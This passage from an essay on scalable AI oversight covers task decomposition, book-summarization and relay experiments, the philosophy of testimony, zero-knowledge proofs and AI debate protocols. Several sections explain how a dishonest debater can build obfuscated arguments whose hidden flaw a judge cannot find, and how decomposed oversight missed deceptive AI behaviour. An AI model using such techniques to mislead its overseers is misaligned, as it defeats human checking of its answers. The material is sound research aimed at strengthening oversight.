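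An official outside this procedure could insist on reading the reasons before she signs. But any message long enough to show her how the contract fits together could also contain the kind of misleading argument that the limit is meant to keep out.

Saunders quotes an example from Christiano of how low-bandwidth checking could work. Two debaters disagree about what a picture shows, and a judge must decide who is right. One debater claims that the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears, then supports the claim about the ears with one about two lines that meet at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano had played three rounds of this game and thought an honest debater could win quite easily. If he is right, the judge ends up with good grounds to believe that the picture shows a cat, having seen at most one pixel of it.

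People might still understand the method even if nobody follows a particular answer. Christiano thought that repeatedly using a small set of simple questions and responses might be enough to produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. He estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it will rest on an explicit set that people understand, and otherwise it will rest on a messy set learned from human behaviour.

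### Knowledge that people cannot break into pieces

People can use some of their knowledge only when they see a whole task. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in these discussions, gave the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence by reading it, but may be unable to explain how. In that case, they can't divide the work among people who each see two words, because they can't write down the knowledge those people would need.

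Christiano accepted this and proposed to break tasks down anyway. No translator would see the whole sentence, so translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the system learned to make good use of outside sources, including human experts. Saunders had thought of iterated amplification as a way for AI to learn from how people reason. He came to the less comfortable conclusion that, with low-bandwidth overseers, people would first have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, and the AI would learn those.

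The contract readers would lose some of this knowledge too. An experienced construction lawyer who read the whole contract might sense that the liability clause was oddly generous before she could say why, and look for the catch. With only ten pages, she would have less to compare the clause with. If the overseer relies on this kind of skill, a thousand-word summary offers little to apply it to.

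### Judging summaries of unread books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI applied a decomposition much like the contract example to novels. The researchers used GPT-3, an early large language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and usually needed two more rounds to reach a single summary of the book.

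Labellers wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two, and the model learned from these summaries and choices. They judged each summary only against the text the model had in front of it. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries, usually written by a model, so a labeller could approve a summary without knowing whether it fitted the book. This saved a great deal of time, because a labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took.

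But to judge the final summaries, the team needed people who had read the books. Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15 per cent received a 5, scores that labellers also gave to some human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and they scored lower than any of the separate steps because errors built up from one step to the next.

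The final summary also left out useful detail. Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions about stories using only the summaries. On a measure of how closely the wording of its answers matched the reference answers, the model scored 21.0 with the summaries one level below the top and 18.5 with only the final summary.

Some mistakes resembled the one about the contract. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, which the model summarized as a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter shows that he is asking her to dance. Wu and colleagues also point out that a clue in a mystery may matter only because of what happens much later. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they are what the book is about.

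Wu and colleagues gave the model its earlier summaries as context, which helped, but they would also have liked labellers to consult the original text when a summary was confusing. They left this out because of the model's short memory and the extra work involved. In the forum discussion *Summarizing books with human feedback*, a member of the team explained why good summaries would eventually need something like this. If a character in the second chapter is missing from the summary of the first, the person or model working on the second chapter should be able to find out who the character is by querying a model that has read the first.

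Newer models can process a whole novel at once, so developers no longer have to cut it up, but people still need 12 hours to read one. The experiment showed that labellers who don't know a book can give feedback good enough to improve a model's summaries of it. But only people who had read the books could discover how much those summaries missed.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a research nonprofit, tested decomposition with people in every role. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns at 40 math puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each player had ten minutes with the problem, the shared notes and the code so far, then handed over to someone new to the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players spent 48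 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four of the 40.

The players could see the problem but often had too little time to take it in. One recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. This player made the most progress when earlier players had left a job that could be done without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that was still there when the last player finished.

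In the contract example, the overseer didn't have the words she needed. The relay players could open everything, but none of them held enough of it in mind at once to see what was wrong. The relay experiment is only weak evidence about decomposition in general, because the players were inexperienced and their time was spread across many problems, only 25 of which got more than five players. Goldhaber later wrote that he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame.

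The relay also didn't force anyone to divide a problem up. Ought required this division in other experiments with a program called Mosaic, which showed each user one subquestion without the rest of the tree. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes users called oracles, who had unlimited budgets and all the background information. They answered the subquestions that were least useful for testing whether decomposition works, and left the more interesting ones to participants who lacked that information.

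### Recent experiments with people in the tree

In newer experiments, an AI model usually divides up the question and people handle some of the pieces. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answer them. Where its stated confidence in an answer was below 80 per cent, people recruited online gave their own answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one, so there was no human at the top of the decomposition.

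They tried this on the questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a web search, but fell by about 42 on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on 30 questions or fewer, so its exact size means little.

The result for deception is more informative, because Xu and colleagues could see why the method failed. Participants had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving deceptively, and splitting up the task did not help on any of three sets of such questions. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice. No subtask was about whether the AI was acting suspiciously, so nobody considered it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* takes this result as a sign that it is still unclear which tasks people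 can usefully decompose, and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they do. Follow-up questions might have helped, but only if someone still had the original question in mind.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, focus instead on what the overseer wants. Their system helps people who aren't software experts to specify a website. It divides the plan into a tree of small decisions, and at each one the user picks or ranks options, or answers that they don't know or don't care. The system uses these answers to adjust the remaining questions, then writes the full specification. With GPT-5, the specifications met 67 per cent of the requirements the user had in mind, compared with 50 per cent after an ordinary conversation.

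Another model played the user in most of these tests, and the only real user worked on ten cases. Zhou and colleagues designed the system so that users can guide it "without needing a holistic understanding", and the results suggest that this partly works. A user can know what they want at each point and still be unable to tell whether their choices fit together. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and settle firmly on the wrong goal.

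Overseers can also estimate how often a system is right when no human can judge any whole answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), experts provide "complementary labels", which record that a particular answer is wrong without giving the right one. Suppose an AI system attributes each fault on the transit line to the track, the signals, the power supply or the vehicles. The city sends each fault to an engineer from a randomly chosen field, who can tell only whether the fault belongs to that field.

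When the engineer replies that it doesn't, that rules out one of the three wrong answers. If the system's answer was wrong, there is a one in three chance that it was the one the engineer ruled out. So if the system gives a ruled-out answer in 5 per cent of these cases, it is probably wrong in about 15 per cent of them. The city can estimate the system's accuracy this way even if none of its engineers could explain why a train stopped.

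## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

An overseer at the top of a decomposition relies almost entirely on what the system tells them. Philosophers call this testimony, meaning anything a person believes because someone or something else said so. Most agree that testimony can pass on knowledge. For example, a tourist in Chicago can come to know where the Sears Tower is by asking a passer-by. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can also pass on understanding.

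### The child and the burned house

In *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, Pritchard (2009) imagines that faulty wiring has burned down his house and that he understands how. When his young son asks why the house burned down, Pritchard tells him it was the faulty wiring, but the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

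If Pritchard is right, knowing why something happened isn't enough for understanding why. Zagzebski goes further and denies that anyone can give understanding to another person just by telling. Hills says, a little more cautiously, that testimony is not usually a good way to get it. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can come to know why something happened by taking someone's word for it, with little effort.
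2. To understand why it happened, the person must also grasp how the cause led to the effect.
3. People have to do this grasping for themselves.
4. Taking someone's word for the cause doesn't do it for them.
5. So testimony can supply the materials for understanding, but not understanding itself.

Most of the dispute is about whether people have to grasp things for themselves, and what follows if they do. Zagzebski thinks the learner's own mind has to do the work, so a good teacher can only "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and can't guarantee the result. Hills thinks of grasp as a set of abilities, which usually take practice to acquire. She points out that hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook. Pritchard treats understanding as an achievement that involves overcoming a real obstacle or using considerable skill. A tourist in Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions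 does neither, and the passer-by deserves most of the credit for what the tourist comes to know.

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a jury believes hearsay about something only an eyewitness could know. It reaches the right verdict but lacks *epistêmê*, which Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, took to mean understanding. He held that seeing how the steps of a proof hang together "is something one can only do for oneself".

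### Whether the boy knows as much as his father

Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, argues that understanding why something happened is simply knowing why it happened. If so, people who can learn the reason by being told can also come to understand by being told. But Sliwa then has to explain what the son lacks in Pritchard's case, where a father and son seem to have the same knowledge but only the father understands. She denies that they have the same knowledge.

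The father already knows that insulation can fray, that a bad cable can overheat whatever lies next to it, and that some people burn down their houses for the insurance money. When he learns that the wiring was faulty, he can rule out arson, a forgotten candle, an unattended heater and a careless smoker. The son may be able to rule out only arson, and not, for example, an exploding television. The father learns more from the same words because he already knows more. In Sliwa's view, understanding something better just means knowing more about it.

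So if the boy knows why the house burned down, he must understand why, at least a little. Sliwa accepts this. If the boy has a rough idea of what wiring does, he has some understanding of the fire. If he has no idea, he doesn't really know that faulty wiring caused the fire, only that his father's sentence is true.

Hills thinks most people find it natural to say that someone knows why a thing happened but doesn't understand why. Sliwa replies that such a speaker may mean only that the person knows that a certain sentence is true. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that ordinary speech settles the matter, because someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say "I don't really know why it burned down" as "I understand why, but I don't get how the fire started".

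*Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* raises another objection to reductionism, arguing that Sliwa's version leads to a vicious infinite regress. The case of Grimm's student, who accepted each step of a proof on a teacher's word, raises a further difficulty. The boy could learn by rote that insulation frays, that bare wires spark and that sparks light dry wood, and still have no idea whether better insulation would have saved the house. If his father told him that, he could learn it by rote too. He seems to need to be able to use what he knows to answer questions nobody has answered for him. If that ability is itself a kind of knowledge, as Sliwa would have to say, it is a kind that telling doesn't reliably produce.

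### Explanations for prepared listeners

Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, agrees that no one can pass on a grasp of something, but he thinks people can still gain some understanding from testimony. Suppose someone who has played a few video games asks how to play Pong, and a friend says to move the paddle so that it hits the square. If the person can make sense of that sentence, they understand how to play. Boyd calls this "easy understanding".

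What counts as easy depends on the listener. A boxer who has fought right-handed opponents for years may hear that beating a left-hander is much the same, except that she has to counter the left hand. She can "slot in" this information among connections she already grasps, whereas a beginner might have to spar with a left-hander before understanding the same advice. Boyd allows that for a beginner in a difficult subject, telling may only lay the groundwork for understanding.

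Boyd also points out that gaining knowledge from testimony takes some work. Listeners have to make sense of the words, form the belief themselves and, on many accounts, watch for signs that the speaker is unreliable. If a person can do this much work and still count as learning a fact by testimony, the boxer, whose work is equally light, should count as gaining understanding by testimony. Her understanding can also be an achievement even though it came easily. Boyd borrows an example from Pritchard, who counts a long putt by the golfer Tiger Woods as an achievement even though Woods sinks it easily, because of skills he worked hard to acquire.

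*On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti 2019) is mainly about what lets telling pass on understanding. On Malfatti's account, a person understands a fact when it fits with everything else they accept, meaning that they could have expected it, it contradicts nothing they believe, and it has a place among the other things they know about the subject. An explanation can bring this about only if the listener can make sense of the words and finds them believable. She thinks it is simpler to explain the case of Pritchard's boy by his not knowing what "faulty wiring" means than by a failure to grasp.

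A listener who lacks the background to use an idea can't make up for it by trusting the speaker. Malfatti discusses an example in which an angel tells Isaac Newton that gravity is not a force but an effect of curved space-time. Newton is religious and believes the angel completely. But he is no closer to understanding gravity, because he has none of the mathematics he would need to use the idea, and it contradicts much of what he has good reason to believe.

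An explanation can also answer one question and raise another. Suppose a pupil believes that Louis XVI of France had absolute power, and her teacher says he was beheaded because he was sentenced to death in a regular trial. She can now say why he died, but not how a court could try a king who was the source of law. To help her understand, the teacher has to find out what she believes about the king's power and give her a reason to revise that belief. Malfatti thinks good explainers notice what their listeners already believe and adjust their explanations accordingly.

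Boyd assumes that the speaker understands the subject, and it isn't clear that an AI system does. But he also says that if people learn from a speaker's words regardless of what is in the speaker's mind, they should be able to gain understanding in the same way. Malfatti, in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), argues that speakers who don't understand a topic can deliberately produce understanding in others through a theory or some other representation. For instance, a substitute teacher might read out a sound textbook explanation that she can't follow herself, and a well-prepared pupil might understand it. An overseer could then understand a design from an AI system's explanation even if the system understands nothing.

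### Telling someone how to do something

Grimm used to stress that people have to see connections for themselves. In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019), he still thinks that telling people about connections cannot guarantee that they will see them, but he now thinks that it often works, much as it can pass on a skill.

Grimm argues that knowledge, like understanding and skill, has to be assembled by the person who receives it. He compares passing these things on to giving someone a corkscrew, which you can hand over whole or as a box of parts to put together. Many philosophers think knowledge arrives whole, while understanding and skill arrive in parts. Grimm replies that the sentence "phonemes can take variant allophones" passes on no knowledge of language to someone who has never heard those terms. And if a friend says there isn't any food in the house and suggests ordering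 pizza, you have to work out whether he means that the cupboards are empty or that the food belongs to his housemate.

In Grimm's view, philosophers have compared easy examples of knowledge with hard examples of skill and understanding. Few people learn to swim or play a tricky guitar riff from an explanation. But someone who has never mixed a cocktail can learn how to make a Tom Collins from spoken instructions. How easily knowledge, skill or understanding passes from one person to another depends on how well prepared the listener is.

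Telling can pass on understanding just as easily. Grimm was waiting at Paddington Station in London when he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross, and that a bus was waiting up the stairs and to the left. He thinks that everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late and knew how to reach King's Cross. He answers the objection that this is very little understanding by saying that it is still understanding, just as a mild case of flu is still flu.

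That seems right, but an overseer often needs more than a mild case. The passengers could rule out a strike or a broken signal, but few could have said how long the delay would last or whether it would spread to other lines. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to reach King's Cross, but someone deciding whether to cancel the next ten trains would need to ask more questions.

### Whether the listener's work counts

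Both sides accept that listeners have to put the reasons together themselves and that a good explainer can make this easier. They disagree about whether gaining understanding this way counts as learning from testimony. Zagzebski would say that the teacher provides the conditions in which the student produces the understanding. Grimm would say that all learning from testimony takes some work by the listener, so understanding can still come from testimony even if the listener has to put the reasons together.

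Part of the disagreement is about what "transmit" means. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, examined three arguments that testimony can't transmit understanding. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, replied that Malfatti gives no positive argument that it can, and only defends a conception of transmission broad enough to allow it.

Hazlett offers a more useful test of what someone has learned from testimony. When you believe something on a historian's word, you will give it up if the historian turns out to be a fraud. You can refer people who ask for evidence to the historian, and blame the historian if the claim is false. Hazlett thinks all this can also be true of understanding gained from someone's explanation. Blame applies less well to an AI system. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that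 scientists can't sanction such a system as they would a colleague, though they can hold its developers to account.

Hazlett's features can apply to one part of an explanation and not to another. The accelerator engineer knows from her own training how the size of a bend depends on the strength of the magnets, but she takes the system's word that stronger magnets aren't available. If she later finds that the system makes up facts about magnets, she will have to give up the conclusion that the ring must be 27 kilometres long, but she will still see how its length depends on the magnets. She needs to know which parts of her understanding depend on the system's word, though it matters little here whether her understanding as a whole counts as testimonial.

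### Three kinds of report

The engineer had thought that the ring could be much smaller for electrons with a seventieth of the protons' momentum. The system could correct her by giving only the answer, by giving the answer with reasons, or by giving reasons that fit what she already knows and letting her question them.

Suppose the system tells an overseer only "Use protons." If the system is reliable, she can come to know that protons are the better choice. Neither side of the debate thinks this answer makes her understand why, because it contains no reason. A physicist might see the reason immediately, but would have to supply it herself.

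An answer with reasons might be "Use protons, because electrons in such a small ring would lose too much energy to synchrotron radiation." On Sliwa's view, if the engineer learns from this why protons are better, she understands why, and the more she now knows, the better she understands. Boyd, Malfatti and Grimm would ask how well prepared she is. The physicist could understand the choice from this one sentence, while the engineer might understand only part of it. The project manager may never have heard of synchrotron radiation, and would be in much the same position as Pritchard's boy. Zagzebski and Hills would say that the sentence gives all three of them material for understanding, and that whether they understand depends on what they then do with it.

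For a fitted report, the system would start from the engineer's formula for the radius of a bend. It could tell her that the formula gives the tightest bend the magnets allow but leaves out the energy that a charged particle radiates as it turns. For particles of the same very high energy on the same bend, this loss falls with the fourth power of the particle's mass:

loss ∝ 1/m⁴

A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so it loses about 1,836⁴, or 11 trillion, times less. The engineer might then ask about muons, which resemble electrons but are about 207 times as heavy. Before the system replies, she applies the same reason to this new case and works out that muons would lose about 207⁴, or 1.8 billion, times less than electrons. She still has to take the system's word for other facts, such as how long a muon at rest typically lasts, which is only about two millionths of a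 second.

Boyd, Malfatti and Grimm would expect this kind of report to produce understanding most often. Sliwa also has a reason to prefer it, since she thinks that what a person already knows limits what they can learn from a single telling. Hazlett notes that explanations often take this form, with comparisons and questions in both directions. Zagzebski and Hills could also agree that the engineer ends up understanding the choice, but they would say she reached that understanding through her own work, with the system's guidance.

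A report can also fit well with what the listener believes and still be false. Malfatti imagines a beginner in astronomy who wonders why some planets seem to move backwards at times. Someone tells her that they travel in small circles while also circling the earth. This makes sense to her, contradicts nothing she believes and resolves her puzzlement, but she doesn't understand the planets' motion. Malfatti recommends testing beliefs against experience and against what other people think, especially experts. An overseer who only asks the system more questions may just get more false answers that fit.

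### Understanding held by a group

Perhaps a group of people and AI models could understand an answer even if the overseer doesn't. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a scientific community can understand something that no single member fully grasps, if its members grasp different parts and depend on one another. But they repeat Boyd's warning that group understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything, and they require that the grasp be spread among human members. In the contract example, nobody connected the definition of "Losses" with the liability clause, so the group didn't understand what the city could recover. If one of the AI assistants had made the connection, it might be fair to say that the group understood. Heidari and Mohseni would answer that this adds nothing to human understanding, which they consider an indispensable aim of science. The official who has to sign the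 contract would also still need the connection explained to her before she could judge a proposed change to the definition.

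## How an answer can be checked without being understood

If the official only wanted to check the sum the city could recover, she might need no explanation. Computer scientists have found ways to check an answer while learning almost nothing about why it is right. The extreme case is a zero-knowledge proof, an exchange in which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

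### Two balls that look the same

Columbia University's *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* uses the example of two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Peggy can see the difference, but Victor is colour-blind. He shows her a ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and randomly either swaps the balls or leaves them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

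If the balls were the same colour, Peggy could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Victor has excellent grounds to believe that the balls differ in colour, but he still has no idea which one is red.

Victor does need to understand the test. He has to see why someone guessing would soon fail, and that the test is worthless if Peggy can see his hands in a mirror. He also relies on the balls being otherwise identical, because a scratch on one would let Peggy pass even if they were the same colour. So he understands how the check works but nothing about the colours themselves. If someone hands him a third ball and asks which of the two it matches, he has to ask Peggy.

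Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2023), in *On the works of Avi Wigderson*, give a mathematical example. Someone who knows that

1,013,883,390,263,903 = 32,722,259 × 30,984,517

can prove that the large number has a factor ending in 7 by showing the two factors. A zero-knowledge proof would establish the same thing and keep the factors secret. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, who introduced the idea in 1982, also made it precise. The checker learns nothing if they could have produced a record of the exchange by themselves that no efficient test could tell from a real one. Victor's record is a list of swaps and correct answers, which he could have written at his desk without ever meeting Peggy.

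Goldwasser and her colleagues had such proofs only for a few special problems. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson then showed that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, every statement with a short proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. They translated each statement into a puzzle about colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, covers every point, and lets the checker uncover any two that are linked. If the colouring is valid, the checker sees two different colours, and the prover shuffles again for the next check. If the network has 100 links and the prover has no valid colouring, each check has at most a 99% chance of missing the fault. The chance that 1,500 checks all miss it is less than one in three million.

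These examples show that someone can be almost certain an answer is right while understanding nothing about why, even when a complete explanation exists. In practice, though, an overseer would rarely want an AI system to hide its reasons.

### Proofs that readers can check for themselves

Victor would have trouble convincing anyone else, because a colleague who reads his record has to trust that he chose the swaps at random and didn't make it all up. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an older idea of proof, in which a proof is an explanation that produces certainty, "and ideally, understanding", in any mathematician willing and able to follow it.

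Mathematicians have fast tests that resemble Victor's. The Miller-Rabin test checks whether a number is prime by running calculations with randomly chosen numbers. If the number is not prime, each calculation fails to detect this at most a quarter of the time. Ten calculations therefore all fail at most once in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, the same odds as Victor's 20 rounds. But mathematicians don't generally accept passing the test as a proof that the number is prime.

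The philosopher Don Fallis thinks mathematicians have no good reason to reject probabilistic proofs, since they accept arguments that are much more likely to contain mistakes. One example is the classification of the finite simple groups, a result in algebra with a proof of around 10,000 pages that no one person has been able to follow in full. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replied that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps. In principle, experts could check each page of the classification this way. But a list of ten successful Miller-Rabin calculations, which use randomly chosen numbers to test whether another number is prime, is convincing only to someone who believes the author really picked those numbers at random and didn't leave out any that failed.

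Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, rejects this distinction and argues that randomised arguments are transferable on any suitable definition. A doubtful reader can repeat the Miller-Rabin test with their own numbers. Victor's colleague can also repeat the test with the balls, but only if Peggy is there to answer. Similarly, people can check many of an AI system's answers again only while they have access to the system.

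Transferability matters to an overseer who has to justify a decision to others, such as a city council, but it doesn't guarantee understanding. A reader can confirm each step of a long proof without seeing why the author took them in that order, and a program can confirm every step of a machine-checked proof. Easwaran thinks transferability describes what mathematicians accept, but he leaves open whether they are right to insist on it.

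### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Most questions put to an amplified system have no test as simple as Victor's. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes to create one by having two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most information that was true and useful.

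"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no way to change the judge's mind again.

A full comparison of holiday destinations would cover beaches, weather, prices and other options such as Hawaii. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and replies as a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. The reason for the answer is the whole tree, which they say "is too large to show to a human". But a single path can be evidence about the rest if both debaters are strong, because each would have taken a better branch if there had been one. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game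 of Go can conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

They also show how a judge can settle a question by checking a tiny part of it. There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. The judge asks her to split the count at 500,000, and she reports 41,538 primes below that point and 36,961 above it. The second figure is one too high, so Bob challenges it. Alice then splits that range, and so on. After at most 20 splits, she is left defending a single number, perhaps 999,999, which she counted as prime. The judge sees that it is divisible by 3, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

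### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues state the general result in the language of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice can win this short debate if

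there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debates of this form cover every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A judge who checked a single solution, with no opponent to criticise it, would be limited to the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

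For any PSPACE problem, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer if both debaters always make the best possible move. Finding that move may take unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call these complexity-theory arguments "analogies only". Whether debate works with people depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test. In their first experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

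Later work reduced what the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation carried out by a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, this takes 20 bits for the gate's number and three for the values. Twenty-three bits can take about 8.4 million values, well below the 100 million messages that Christiano felt fairly safe letting an overseer see. The debaters again have unlimited computing power.

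### What the judge knows at the end

The judge in the debate about primes learns why 999,999 is not a prime, and so why Alice's count is wrong. If Alice's count were right and Bob challenged it anyway, the judge would confirm that she was right about one number and learn nothing directly about the other 999,999. To trust the total, the judge would have to assume that Bob looked hard for a mistake and would have found one, and so, like Victor, would rely mainly on understanding the test. Elizabeth Barnes, a researcher who tested debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing debater raised the relevant criticisms.

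The holiday judge would get mixed results on the four questions about understanding. They could explain why the passport is no obstacle, and would recognise a bad argument that ignored expedited service. But if the price of flights to Bali doubled, they couldn't say whether Alaska was now the better choice, because the debaters never discussed money.

Some researchers want debate to give people understanding as well as a way to check answers. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic hoped that whenever people rely on a system's answer, the process would lead back to a setting where a human "fully understood why that answer is correct". Debate can lead to a small claim that the judge fully understands, but the judge may still have to trust the debaters about how that claim bears on the original question.

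### Arguments with a hidden flaw

*Debate update* describes the main objection to debate, which Barnes and Christiano found when they tested it with people in every role. Debaters who knew some physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument.

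Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A judge with time to check ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. Otherwise the judge sees ten sound steps, just as they would if the whole argument were sound. They would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the error.

The honest debater was supposed to solve this by pointing to the false step, but may know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no such factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would need to find a factor to say which.

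Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which they could not distinguish from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

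A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones may be long too. An expert may be justified in being 90 per cent sure of an answer because of concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. To give the layperson steps they can check, the expert may have to make an argument very different from the reasoning that led them to the answer, and may be unable to find an error in that argument themselves. Barnes told Filan that debate is also a poor way to draw out knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb worked on all my training data", since nobody can check that without going through the data.

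Debate helps a judge because the debaters can spot bad reasons, so it is much less useful when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano thought this problem might also limit iterated amplification.

### Making the arguer find the error

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side can always succeed with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. A programmer, for instance, would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

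Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this by changing who has to find the error. They first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
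3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability was, provided she correctly says whether it was too high or too low. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, it will probably be true, and Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he will be off by only 1 point. Under the older rules, Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw, but under these rules Alice gains little unless she can find an error in his estimates.

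This makes things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true and her conclusion depends on all of them. If Bob still gives each a 90 per cent chance and treats them as independent, he will give the conclusion only a 35 per cent chance. Alice knows that this is far too low, but each of the probabilities she can challenge is off by only 10 points.

The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. A conclusion that needs only a majority of studies to support it can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

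The honest prover must also be able to answer every subquestion that might come up. If it can, and the argument is stable, it can win. An honest Bob with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. But the protocol rejects a true answer when every available argument for it is unstable. The bound on Bob's work also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can't split a claim into many pieces at once.

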